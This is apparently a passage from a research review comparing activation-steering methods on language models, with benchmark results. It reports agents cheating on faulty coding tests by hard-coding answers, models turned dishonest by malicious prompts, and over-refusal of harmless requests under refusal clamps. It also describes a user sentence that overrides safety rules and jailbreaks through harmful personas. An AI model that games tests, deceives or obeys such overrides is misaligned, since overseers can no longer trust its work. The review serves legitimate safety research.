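| DeepSeek 7B | 18.6 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 25.2 | 16.0 | 15.4 |

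LinEAS did much better on Gemma, but on the other three models the two methods differed by little more than the variation between runs. Fitting took 564 seconds rather than 16, which hardly matters for an edit that a developer fits once.

A joint fit also lets the developer penalise the number of coordinates the edit changes. On Qwen 7B, editing about 1% of them reduced toxicity as much as editing nearly all of them, and the model's scores on general tests improved. Sparse edits also combine better. On Gemma 2 2B, applying LinEAS maps for two concepts in sequence produced both concepts in 19% of texts, compared with 1.3% for Linear-AcT and 17% for a prompt that asked for both. Linear-AcT probably fails because the first map shifts the activations away from the distribution the second map was fitted to.

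### Clusters and a transport plan

A single line per coordinate treats all toxic text alike, though insults and threats may occupy different regions of activation space. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, therefore divide the activations into clusters. Their method, CHaRS, works as follows:

1. A standard clustering algorithm groups the source activations, and separately the target activations, and represents each cluster by its mean.
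2. An optimal transport calculation produces a plan, a table of how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster. A smoothing term discourages all-or-nothing assignments.
3. Each source cluster gets a displacement, the vector from its mean to the average of the target means assigned to it.
4. At run time, each token moves by a weighted average of these displacements, with more weight on the clusters nearest to it.

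Tokens in different regions can therefore move in different directions, whereas adding a single vector moves them all in the same direction. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) derives a similarly token-dependent edit from a different optimisation problem, with the plain difference in means as a special case.

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 toxic prompts. Switching from Linear-AcT to CHaRS reduced the share of toxic continuations from 0.67% to 0.53% on Gemma 2 2B, from 1.93% to 1.23% on Llama 3 8B and from 1.80% to 1.03% on Qwen 2.5 7B. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Giving each cluster its own spread, as the full theory recommends, did not improve results further, perhaps because there was too little data to estimate the spreads.

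### How much the plan adds to a difference in means

The toxicity tests did not compare CHaRS with plain addition. Makarov (2026) made that comparison in *One Vector or Many?*. Before doing so, he proved that for any plan, the average displacement, weighted by source cluster size, equals the difference in means. This result explains much of what he found.

Suppose, for example, that half the source values are 3 and half are 7, while half the target values are 1 and half are 3, so the means are 5 and 2. Pairing 3 with 1 and 7 with 3 gives displacements of −2 and −4. Pairing them the other way gives 0 and −6. Sending both clusters to the target mean of 2 gives −1 and −5. The average displacement is −3 in each case because every plan has to move the whole source onto the whole target. The choice of plan changes a token's displacement only if the token's weights differ from the cluster sizes.

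With the toxicity settings in its released code, CHaRS barely differs from adding the difference in means. The code forms four clusters from the averages of whole texts. These averages lie close together and far from any single token, so a typical token is almost equally distant from all four clusters. Makarov measured the average push on Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B and found it within 3% of the difference in means. He then compared CHaRS, applied at every layer, with Mean-AcT on toxicity and perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text), using two models at two strengths. All eight comparisons met his criterion for equivalence, a margin of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. He did not see the advantage over Linear-AcT that Abdullaev and colleagues reported on Gemma, and he did not test the Llama and Qwen models on which they reported larger advantages.

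Makarov also built a version whose edits can differ from addition. It uses 32 clusters of individual tokens and gives nearly all the weight to the closest ones. At three times the normal strength, it left 37% to 39% less toxicity than addition on Gemma and 51% to 61% less on Granite. Addition at that strength had already removed 76% to 85% of the toxicity, so in the main run toxic continuations per 3,000 prompts fell from 50 with addition to 26 with the clustered version on Gemma, and from 128 to 30 on Granite. Addition could reach the same toxicity only at a higher strength, where its text was less fluent.

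But it is unclear how much of this gain comes from treating tokens differently. A control map made from the same clusters, which gave nearly every token the same push, left about 30% less toxicity than addition did on both models. On Gemma, the selective map was not significantly better than this control, so part of the benefit may come from a better single vector. The choice of plan can also damage the text. With the smoothing set as in the CHaRS code, the selective map reduced the text to repeated fragments, which the toxicity classifier scored as less toxic.

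Makarov repeated the tests on quantized models, which store weights at lower precision to save memory. When he refitted the clustered maps at the CHaRS bandwidth, four-bit storage shifted their average push by 11% to 13%, about as much as it shifted the difference in means. The selective map still removed 88% to 92% of toxicity under both four-bit and eight-bit storage. Reusing the full-precision map on the four-bit model raised toxicity by at most 14% of the level that addition leaves, so a developer may not need to refit the map. All these results cover one behaviour in two small models, with continuations of at most 50 tokens, and Makarov chose his settings on the same prompts he used to test them.

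### A matched population and the individual input

Even if two distributions match perfectly, we learn little about how the edit changes single inputs. Consider the function 2 − ½(p − 5), which sends tokens at 1, 3, 5 and 9 to 4, 3, 2 and 0. It reverses their order, so the most toxic token ends up with the lowest value. Because a normal distribution is symmetrical, this function produces exactly the same target distribution as the transport map, so no one could tell the two apart from a histogram of the edited activations alone.

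The transport map is the better choice because it moves activations less, which probably preserves more of their meaning. Fitting the map does not test this assumption. The source and target texts are not paired, so the data contain no correct destination for any particular toxic sentence. An average can also hide opposite effects on individual prompts. Compared with addition, Makarov's selective map at twice the normal strength on Granite lowered the toxicity score by more than 0.05 on 10.2% of prompts and raised it by more than 0.05 on 7.0%. On Gemma the figures were 5.9% and 4.5%.

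The match may also fail for the population as a whole when the method handles coordinates one at a time. Suppose the source activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the target activations are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate takes the values 1 and −1 equally often in both sets, so a method like Linear-AcT leaves every activation unchanged. But a later layer that adds the two coordinates gets 2 or −2 from the source and always 0 from the target. LinEAS also compares coordinates separately. It fits the layers jointly, but a mismatch in how coordinates vary together affects the fit only if it changes the distributions of individual coordinates at a later layer.

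Abdullaev and colleagues give a map that matches the joint structure of normal distributions: T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁), where m₁ and m₂ are the source and target mean activations and the matrix A reshapes the source's correlations into the target's. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred examples, so CHaRS drops the correlations. Its clusters recover some joint structure, because each cluster mean is a whole vector, but all the tokens near one cluster move almost alike.

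Matching could be useful even if it gets some inputs wrong. As with caps, an edit may do less damage if it keeps activations within the model's normal range. That is plausible, but on toxicity the mean shift did as well as the full line, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the means.

### A coin flip per token

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, ask whether steering has to be applied to every token. They build a vector from the ten SAE features that best separate toxic text from harmless text, or emotional text from neutral text. They then add the vector at each token with a fixed probability.

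This widens the spread of activations and does not move them onto a target distribution. In the earlier example, adding −6 with probability one half lowers the mean from 5 to 2, which matches the target mean, but raises the spread from 2 to about 3.6, while the target spread is 1.

Steering fewer tokens keeps the output more fluent. On Gemma 2 2B, both perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the toxicity reduction that came from steering all of them. Inducing an emotion required steering more tokens. On Gemma, raising the share from about 50% to 87% more than doubled the gain in fearful language, from 0.108 to 0.251, but increased the reduction in toxicity only from 0.237 to 0.263.

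It is less clear that the randomness itself helps. Eshraghi and colleagues chose the strength under full steering and then held it fixed, so steering half the tokens also halved the total push. The effect of full steering levels off at high strengths, so some of that push may have been unnecessary. Comparing the coin flip with a fixed pattern, such as steering every second token, would separate the effect of randomness from that of steering less, but they compared it only with no steering, full steering and prompting. Every steered run also used three safeguards, including a clamp on the steered projection. In a test on Gemma, switching the safeguards off raised perplexity from about 30 to 82, so the coin flip alone does not explain why the text stayed fluent.

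Randomness is a drawback in a safety control because it can leave several tokens in a row unedited. If the software edits each token with a probability of one half, any given run of five tokens has a 1 in 32 chance of going unedited. Earlier edits still influence those tokens through attention, but a user who can resample a reply gets a new random selection of edited tokens each time.

### Limiting the change in output

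KL-constrained steering takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If P is the model's original distribution over next tokens and Q is the distribution after the edit, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters, since KL(P‖Q) weights each token by its original probability and KL(Q‖P) by its edited one.

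The simplest way to use the KL divergence is to measure it directly. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries several strengths at each token and uses the largest that keeps KL(P‖Q) below a threshold. The limit then holds at every token, as long as zero is among the strengths, but each trial requires extra computation.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, calculate one strength in advance instead. Their formula uses a, how strongly the vector moves the model's output scores per unit of strength, and L, how much that sensitivity changes as strength increases. When L is small, the limit on strength is close to 2√ε/a, where ε is the permitted divergence, so doubling the strength requires permitting about four times the divergence. The proof requires values of a and L that hold for the given input, but Azizi and colleagues use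 the median of a and the 95th percentile of L over 50 calibration activations. Half of those activations are at least as sensitive as the median, so the proof does not cover every input, even in the calibration set.

They set ε to 0.001, which is a tight limit. If the model gives a token a probability of 50%, the edit can raise it only to about 52%. Rare tokens can rise more in relative terms, and one with a probability of 0.01% could become almost 14 times as likely. Yet their edit shortened a model's reasoning on mathematics problems by up to 67% without loss of accuracy.

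Small changes can have such a large effect because they accumulate. The divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a limit of 0.001 per token allows up to 0.5 over 500 tokens. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to control this total. They use KL(Q‖P), which is harder to control because the expectation is over texts that the edited model writes, so each edit changes the text on which later edits act.

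Entesari and colleagues penalize changes to the output instead of setting a hard limit on them. For each prompt, they search for vectors to add just before the output layer that raise a reward score minus this penalty. For a small edit, the divergence at one token is approximately half the variance of the changes in the output scores, weighted by the original probabilities. A vector that raises every score equally therefore incurs no penalty, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged, while another vector of the same length may incur a large one. They prove that the gradient of the penalty approximates that of the whole-text divergence, with an error that grows with the square of the edit's size, so the approximation is of little use for large edits. In tests on four models, the method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven settings, with diversity and coherence similar to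 those from sampling many replies and keeping the best.

A limit on divergence preserves the unedited model's behavior, including its faults. If a model gives a harmful next token a probability of 90%, an edit within the 0.001 limit can lower it only to about 88.6%. The developer has to loosen the limit on the inputs where the model most needs correcting, but can't identify those inputs from a KL measurement alone.

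## Experiments that compare the operators directly

An edit's operator is the rule that sets the new projection. To test whether one operator works better than another, researchers have to change the operator and keep everything else the same, including the model, direction, layer, tokens and test questions. Strength is the hardest thing to match, because adding 8 to the projection is not equivalent to capping it at 8. Researchers can tune each operator separately and compare the best results, or compare side effects at settings that change the target behaviour equally. Few published comparisons do either throughout.

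### Adding or clamping a sparse autoencoder feature

The largest comparison of adding and clamping comes from Wu and colleagues. They used 500 concepts at each of four sites, which were two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. Each concept had a matching SAE feature, and the edits promoted that feature while the model answered ten everyday instructions. A second language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score for an answer is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

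3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any grade is zero. Each operator was tested at 14 strengths for each concept. The strength that did best on five of the instructions was then scored on the other five.

| Edit | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
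| Clamp | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |
| Floor | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Clamping scored about half as high as addition on average. The floor did no better than the clamp, which is unsurprising because 12 of the 14 clamp strengths were above the feature's highest recorded value, and a floor above every natural value acts as a clamp.

All three scores are very low. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for an answer graded 1 on everything. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most one answer in six scored above zero, and for clamping at most one in eleven did. The experiment ranks two methods that usually failed, so it may be weak evidence of how they rank when they work.

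The size of the gap is also odd, because an SAE clamp should match addition on every token where the feature is off, which is most tokens. Wu and colleagues also noticed that weak clamps affected the model in much the same way as strong ones. Their printed formula may explain both results, because it subtracts the feature's raw reading without applying the threshold that turns weak readings into zero. If the raw reading on an unrelated token were −20, clamping to 5 would add 25 times the feature's direction instead of 5 times. If the code follows the formula, even a weak clamp would make large changes that vary from token to token.

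A second possible reason is that clamping depends on measuring the feature's current activation, which addition doesn't require. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers steered the instruction-tuned model with SAEs trained on the base model, so these measurements may have been less accurate. Clamping did worst on that model. On the 9B model, where the SAEs came from the instruction-tuned version, its score was about twice as high. But the two models also differ in size, which could explain the difference instead.

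Clamping did better than addition in a test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that used a single layer-15 feature for the Eiffel Tower. Both methods used the strength that worked best for addition, about twice the feature's highest natural value and half the length of a typical activation at that layer. Addition averaged 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency, with an overall score of 0.44. More answers included the tower with clamping, and they were no less fluent. This choice of strength should have favoured addition, so the result is fair evidence for clamping, but only for one feature in one model.

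### Choosing a better feature

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in 2026 that the benchmark's SAE scores were low because its features were badly chosen. The benchmark took its concepts from automatically written feature labels, which may not describe what a feature does to the output. Wu and colleagues had tried to correct for this by choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled text, but a feature that detects a concept well can evidently be poor at producing it. Their selection method raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, while the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

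Jørgensen and Hansen therefore selected for both abilities. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. For each feature, they measured how often it was active in a post and how well this frequency predicted the post's tags. They then removed rare tags and features with low estimated steering ability, and kept the 50 best matches. Finally, they chose a clamp value from 100 to 575 for each feature, using 20 instructions instead of 10.

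With these features, clamping came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that scored about 0.6 on the 9B model, but it still did worse than prompting. In the original tests, clamping had scored about 0.12 on that model. The selected features already looked likely to steer well, so a developer who needs to control a particular trait may not find one as good. The reply also does not show whether adding or clamping is better, because Jørgensen and Hansen changed the features and the tuning together and used clamping throughout. It does suggest that the choice of feature can matter more than the operator.

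### Clamping a refusal feature

Promoting a landmark is a convenient test, but a safety control also has to preserve the model's other abilities. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) measured how much a constant clamp impaired those abilities in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the fewer than 100 features active during its refusal. They then clamped candidate features to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe requests.

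The table gives results in percent. The refusal columns use Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that includes disguised requests. The attacks are conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Control | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Attacks that succeeded | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
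| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Clamp to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Clamp to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

The clamp raised the model's refusal rate on both harmful and harmless prompts. Without an edit, the rate was 52 percentage points higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The difference was 50 points with the clamp at 10 and 28 points at 12, so the clamp did not make refusals more selective.

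Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by about five points and halved the mathematics score. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was getting questions wrong rather than declining them. On MMLU, it had begun to choose option C far more often than the others. Promoting a feature for Western philosophy could damage the benchmarks even more, so the problem is not unique to refusal. A refusal clamp at the much lower value of 2.5 also reduced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

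These main experiments vary the clamp's value but don't compare clamping with addition or scaling, so the losses can't be attributed to clamping specifically. Plain addition might have caused similar losses, since it is equivalent to clamping wherever the feature is off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe, which would leave most harmless requests unsteered.

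### Editing only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues tested a way to edit selectively without a separate classifier at the input. They compared uniform addition with two edits that change a token's activation only if its projection onto a learned direction is below a boundary m. They trained a linear classifier on a model's average activations over honest and dishonest replies, then used its weights as the direction and its decision boundary as m.

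The first selective edit, which they call Steer-to-Target-Projection, moves every token below m to one target value s. The second, Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, reflects the token across the boundary and can overshoot:

p′ = p + 2α(m − p), if p is below m

With α = 1, this is an ordinary reflection. For honesty on Llama 3.3 70B, the chosen setting was α = 4, which multiplies p by −7. Suppose m is 4 and the target value is 10.

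| Edit | p = 1 | p = 3 | p = 3.9 | p = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 6 | 7 | 9 | 9.9 | 11 |
| Target at 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Mirror with α = 4 | 25 | 11 | 4.7 | 5 |

The mirror edit barely moves a token just below the boundary but moves the token at 1 further than either of the other edits does. Both selective edits can also raise a token from below the boundary past one that started above it, which a floor never does.

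The researchers used system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, then measured how far each edit restored the opposite trait. The tests covered 112 honesty scenarios and 40 emotionally difficult prompts. In one honesty scenario, the model has missed a security flaw in a code review and the affected user asks about it. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. For each edit, the researchers chose the setting that scored highest for the trait while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

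| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Honesty, reply tokens only | Compassion | Coherence | Compassion, reply tokens only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good prompt, no edit | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious prompt, no edit | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Addition | 75 | 89 | 38 | 78 | 87 | 62 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 42 | 75 | 91 | 62 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 42 | 71 | 95 | 62 |

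Honesty depended more on which tokens were edited than on which operator was used. Scores were between 62 and 77 when the edits covered both the prompt and the reply, but between 38 and 42 when they covered only the reply. Editing the prompt tokens may weaken the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer, in which case part of the benefit comes from disrupting the attack rather than from making the model more honest.

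The operators differed more in their side effects. Even at the settings chosen for it, addition lowered performance on MMLU, MT-Bench (which grades conversation) and AlpacaEval (which compares answers with those of the unedited model). Stronger additions made performance collapse. The mirror edit preserved capability best. The target edit also preserved it, except when used to promote honesty on Llama.

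Herbster and colleagues trace that exception to the position of the boundary. On Llama, activations from ordinary benchmark questions lie near or below the honesty boundary, so the edit treats them as dishonest. In the example above, the target edit would move a harmless token from 3.9 to 10, while the mirror edit would move it only to 4.7. The real target was also extreme, at 36 standard deviations above the mean for honest replies. Those standard deviations were calculated from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens, but the target was still far from the honest mean. On Qwen3.6 27B, the target edit for honesty did preserve the model's capability. The edit is selective only if ordinary text falls on the right side of the boundary, so developers have to check this for each model.

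The methods differed more in longer conversations. The honesty tests lasted five turns and the compassion tests ten, with a second copy of the model playing the user. The trait persisted under all three edits. Addition caused the most repetition of earlier sentences and phrases, and the mirror edit caused the least. Coherence also fell over the ten compassion turns under addition but held up under the selective edits. In the single-turn compassion tests, addition at high strengths lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

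All three edits used the same direction and, for each trait, the same layer when they covered every token, but the capability tests did not compare them at equal effect. The mirror edit preserved the most capability but restored the least honesty and compassion, so part of its advantage may come from its weaker effect. Addition and the target edit are easier to compare because their trait scores differ by only two or three points. The study's best evidence that selective editing helps is the compassion result, where both restored nearly all of the trait, but the target edit preserved capability and addition did not.

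### Addition, caps and floors against reward hacking

Meek and colleagues compared the operators on much longer tasks. Qwen3.5-27B worked as a coding agent for up to 120 turns on problems whose tests contained deliberate errors. A correct program fails these tests, so the model can pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. They ran each setting twice on each of 30 problems, for a total of 60 runs. They also gave the model the original problems, with valid tests, to check whether the edits made it worse at programming. All edits acted at layer 35 on every generated reasoning token.

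They tested three kinds of direction. The hacking direction comes from the difference in mean activations between passages where the model plans to cheat and passages where it declines to. The spec direction comes from passages where the model cites a model spec, here a written list of principles against reward hacking. The third is a vector they trained to make honest statements more likely and cheating statements less likely.

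The table gives the full results in percent. The brackets contain 90% confidence intervals.

| Control | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved valid problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27 (18–37) | 60 (49–70) | 75 (65–83) |
| Hacking direction, cap at 0 | 10 (5–18) | 67 (56–76) | 75 (65–83) |
| Hacking direction, cap at −4 | 5 (2–12) | 78 (68–86) | 77 (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, cap at −8 | 3 (1–10) | 72 (61–80) | 77 (67–84) |
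| Hacking direction, cap at −12 | 0 (0–4) | 75 (65–83) | 72 (61–80) |
| Hacking direction, cap at −16 | 0 (0–4) | 85 (76–91) | 73 (63–82) |
| Hacking direction, add −2 | 3 (1–10) | 80 (70–87) | 72 (61–80) |
| Hacking direction, add −4 | 2 (0–7) | 88 (80–94) | 70 (60–79) |
| Hacking direction, add −6 | 0 (0–4) | 78 (68–86) | 77 (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, add −8 | 0 (0–4) | 77 (67–84) | 70 (60–79) |
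| Trained vector, cap at −4 | 3 (1–10) | 83 (74–90) | 70 (60–79) |
| Trained vector, cap at −8 | 2 (0–7) | 75 (65–83) | 63 (53–73) |
| Trained vector, cap at −12 | 0 (0–4) | 75 (65–83) | 65 (54–74) |
| Trained vector, add 12 | 0 (0–4) | 88 (80–94) | 77 (67–84) |
| Trained vector, add 16 | 0 (0–4) | 92 (84–96) | 82 (72–88) |
| Trained vector, add 20 | 0 (0–4) | 95 (88–98) | 72 (61–80) |
| Spec direction, floor at 5 | 22 (14–32) | 50 (40–60) | 82 (72–88) |
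| Spec direction, floor at 10 | 20 (13–30) | 62 (51–71) | 78 (68–86) |
| Spec direction, floor at 16.5 | 10 (5–18) | 58 (48–68) | 73 (63–82) |
| Spec direction, add 8 | 3 (1–10) | 80 (70–87) | 72 (61–80) |
| Spec direction, add 16 | 3 (1–10) | 83 (74–90) | 68 (58–77) |
| Model spec in the prompt | 2 (0–7) | 78 (68–86) | 77 (67–84) |

The rows for the hacking direction give the cleanest comparison, because only the operator and its strength change. Both operators can eliminate observed cheating. The smallest addition reduced the cheating rate to 3%, while the cap had to be set at −8 or below to reduce it to 3% or lower. Across all strengths, the model solved about 75% of valid problems with the cap and 72% with addition, a difference too small to separate the two with this many runs. Meek and colleagues report that capping disturbs activations less than addition, but in these tests the smaller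 disturbance did not measurably improve capability.

The best single result came from adding the trained vector at a strength of 16. The model never cheated and solved 82% of valid problems. The apparent gain in capability is only four extra solutions in 60 runs, and the intervals overlap widely. The same vector at a strength of 20 solved only 72%, while the weakest floor also reached 82% but hardly changed the cheating rate. This is good evidence that the edit did little harm, but not that it improved the model's programming. The model could also still cheat occasionally, since the interval around the observed rate of 0% extends to 4%.

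With the trained vectors, the model solved about 77% of valid problems using addition and 66% using the cap, over three strengths each. Meek and colleagues trained a separate vector through each operator, with different learning rates and limits on length, and they kept the threshold fixed at −8 while training the cap's vector. The difference in results could therefore come from either the training or the operator.

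With the spec direction, the floor did much worse than addition, possibly because the floors were too low. Cheating was still falling at the highest floor, from 20% at a floor of 10 to 10% at 16.5. The researchers later used other examples to choose new strengths, then tested the spec direction on 309 written tasks outside coding. A floor of 40 reduced reward hacking from 42% to 30%, and adding 24 reduced it to 27%. The intervals overlap, so this test did not show the clear advantage that addition had in the coding tests.

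Less cheating did not always mean more honest work. In the unedited model, 13% of runs ended with neither a hack nor an honest submission, including runs where the model never submitted an answer. With the hacking direction capped at −8, 25% did. The direction may also affect when the model stops. Meek and colleagues found that moving the model away from hacking along this direction also moves it towards finishing its task, because the passages where it declined to cheat usually came just before it submitted.

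### Why the rankings differ

The studies seem to reach different conclusions about which operator is best, but they do not all test the same thing. The table lists what changed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Did the direction stay the same? | How were strengths chosen? | Does it isolate the operator? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues, adding or clamping | Yes for writing, but the clamp also uses a reading direction | Separately for each operator and concept | Mostly |
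| Herbster and colleagues, uniform or selective edits | Yes | Highest trait score above a coherence limit | Mostly, but the effects are unequal |
| Meek and colleagues, hacking direction | Yes | Several fixed values, not matched | Yes, across the range tested |
| Meek and colleagues, spec direction | Yes | A few fixed values, with floors possibly too low | Only partly |
| Meek and colleagues, trained vectors | No | Several fixed values | No |
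| O'Brien and colleagues, clamp values | Yes | Two main values | No, because the operator does not change |

How the direction was found explains much of the variation in results. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, adding a vector scored from 0.026 to 0.543 depending only on how they had found it, while adding and clamping the same SAE feature gave scores 0.077 apart. The best vector came from a method that learns to detect a concept and produce it at the same time. The worst vector was also trained by adding it to the activations, so training a vector with the operator is not enough by itself. Herbster and colleagues likewise attribute their better results to more specific training data and a search for the right layer.

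The strength of an edit matters because operators that differ little at low strengths can differ a lot at high ones. Wu and colleagues tried clamps at up to 100 times a feature's normal maximum. Meek and colleagues chose caps to separate the hacking and ordinary reasoning they had recorded, and in the coding tests their largest addition along the hacking direction was −8. All of the edits along that direction left programming ability roughly intact, so a gentler operator could have preserved little more of it. Herbster and colleagues used stronger edits, and at those strengths the selective edits did better than addition.

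The task can also favour one operator. Reward hacking appears in bursts, and Meek and colleagues saw the projection become volatile shortly before the model cheated. A cap can cut off such peaks and leave other reasoning alone. When the task is to make a model mention the Eiffel Tower in a business plan, the concept is absent from nearly every token, so a floor or clamp has to change almost all of them and is no longer selective. Restoring honesty under a malicious prompt falls somewhere between these two cases, depending on how many tokens are below the boundary.

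The effect of model size is harder to assess. The clearest failures occurred in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the more successful edits in models with 27 and 70 billion. But the studies of larger models also used directions made for a specific behaviour, while most of the small-model tests used SAE features. None of the comparisons covered here tested the same directions and operators across that whole range of sizes.

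### Prompting as the baseline

A developer who can edit activations can also write a system prompt, so an edit has to offer something that a prompt does not. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, where a language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept, prompting averaged 0.894 and the best activation edit averaged 0.543. On Gemma 2 2B, the best edit came close at one layer, with 0.633 against 0.698. On the 9B model, prompting rose to about 1.07 and the best edit stayed at 0.63 or below. Prompting also scored higher for the Eiffel Tower on Llama 3.1 8B, where a direct instruction scored 1.67 overall and tuned addition scored 0.44.

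Jørgensen and Hansen object that this baseline can seem unfair, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. They acknowledge that this objection matters much less to a developer choosing a control than to someone judging whether SAEs have found meaningful features.

Prompting leads less consistently on safety tests. For Phi-3 Mini, the system prompt reduced successful multi-turn attacks slightly more than the stronger clamp did, and it did not lower mathematics or TruthfulQA scores. But it did worse on single harmful prompts, of which the model refused 69.5% with the system prompt and 90.7% with the clamp at 10. Prompting can also cause excessive refusals. On a second set of harmless requests, which includes questions like how to kill a Python process, refusals rose from 21.6% to 55.2% with the system prompt, 36.4% with the clamp at 10 and 45.6% with the clamp at 12.

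In the honesty tests, the good system prompt scored 93 and the best edit scored 77. These scores are not directly comparable, because the good prompt replaced the malicious one, while the edits had to counteract it. A developer who controls the system prompt can remove a bad instruction, so the edit is more relevant when someone else controls the prompt or when the dishonesty comes from training. On MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, a Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial advice scored 46.2%. The target edit raised this to 79.4% and the mirror edit raised it to 74.6%, both using the direction taken from the model before fine-tuning.

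For reward hacking, putting the model spec in the prompt reduced cheating to 2% while the model still solved 77% of valid problems, about as good as the best edits. When Meek and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any conflicting rule did not apply, most of the improvement disappeared. They argue that edits should be harder to override, since a user can't cancel them with a new instruction. This is plausible, but they didn't test the hostile instruction on a steered model, and a user's message also changes the activations that the edit acts on.

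## Keeping a model within its normal range

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, targets the character a model plays, whereas most of the edits compared so far target one behaviour, such as refusal or cheating. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, and its developers then train it to play one of them, a helpful assistant. If harmful replies tend to appear when the model shifts to another character, a single edit that keeps it in the assistant role could prevent many kinds of harm.

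### From 275 roles to one axis

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under every prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 replies per role. The researchers used a second language model to classify each reply as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. They then computed a vector for each role by averaging the activations over the tokens of the replies that played it.

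Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The direction of greatest variation was nearly the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' default replies, given under neutral instructions or none, lay within 3% of the consultants' end of the range. On the other leading directions, they fell much nearer the middle.

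The Assistant Axis is a difference in means, the default activation minus the average of the fully played roles. Lu and colleagues preferred this to the leading direction because the leading direction may not represent the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, it did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest. The difference in means does not seem to depend much on the exact list of roles. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions. Its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.964, where 1 means the same direction.

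Additive steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its own. When they steered it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in that direction made the models speak in a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant end made them less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona.

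### How conversations drift

Persona drift is movement away from the assistant end during a conversation. Lu and colleagues ran 100 simulated conversations for each model in each of four areas, and repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user. Every combination of tested model and user model showed drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on any momentum of its own, although the user's messages also depend on the conversation so far. Projections were high after requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits, and low after emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect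 on its own nature.

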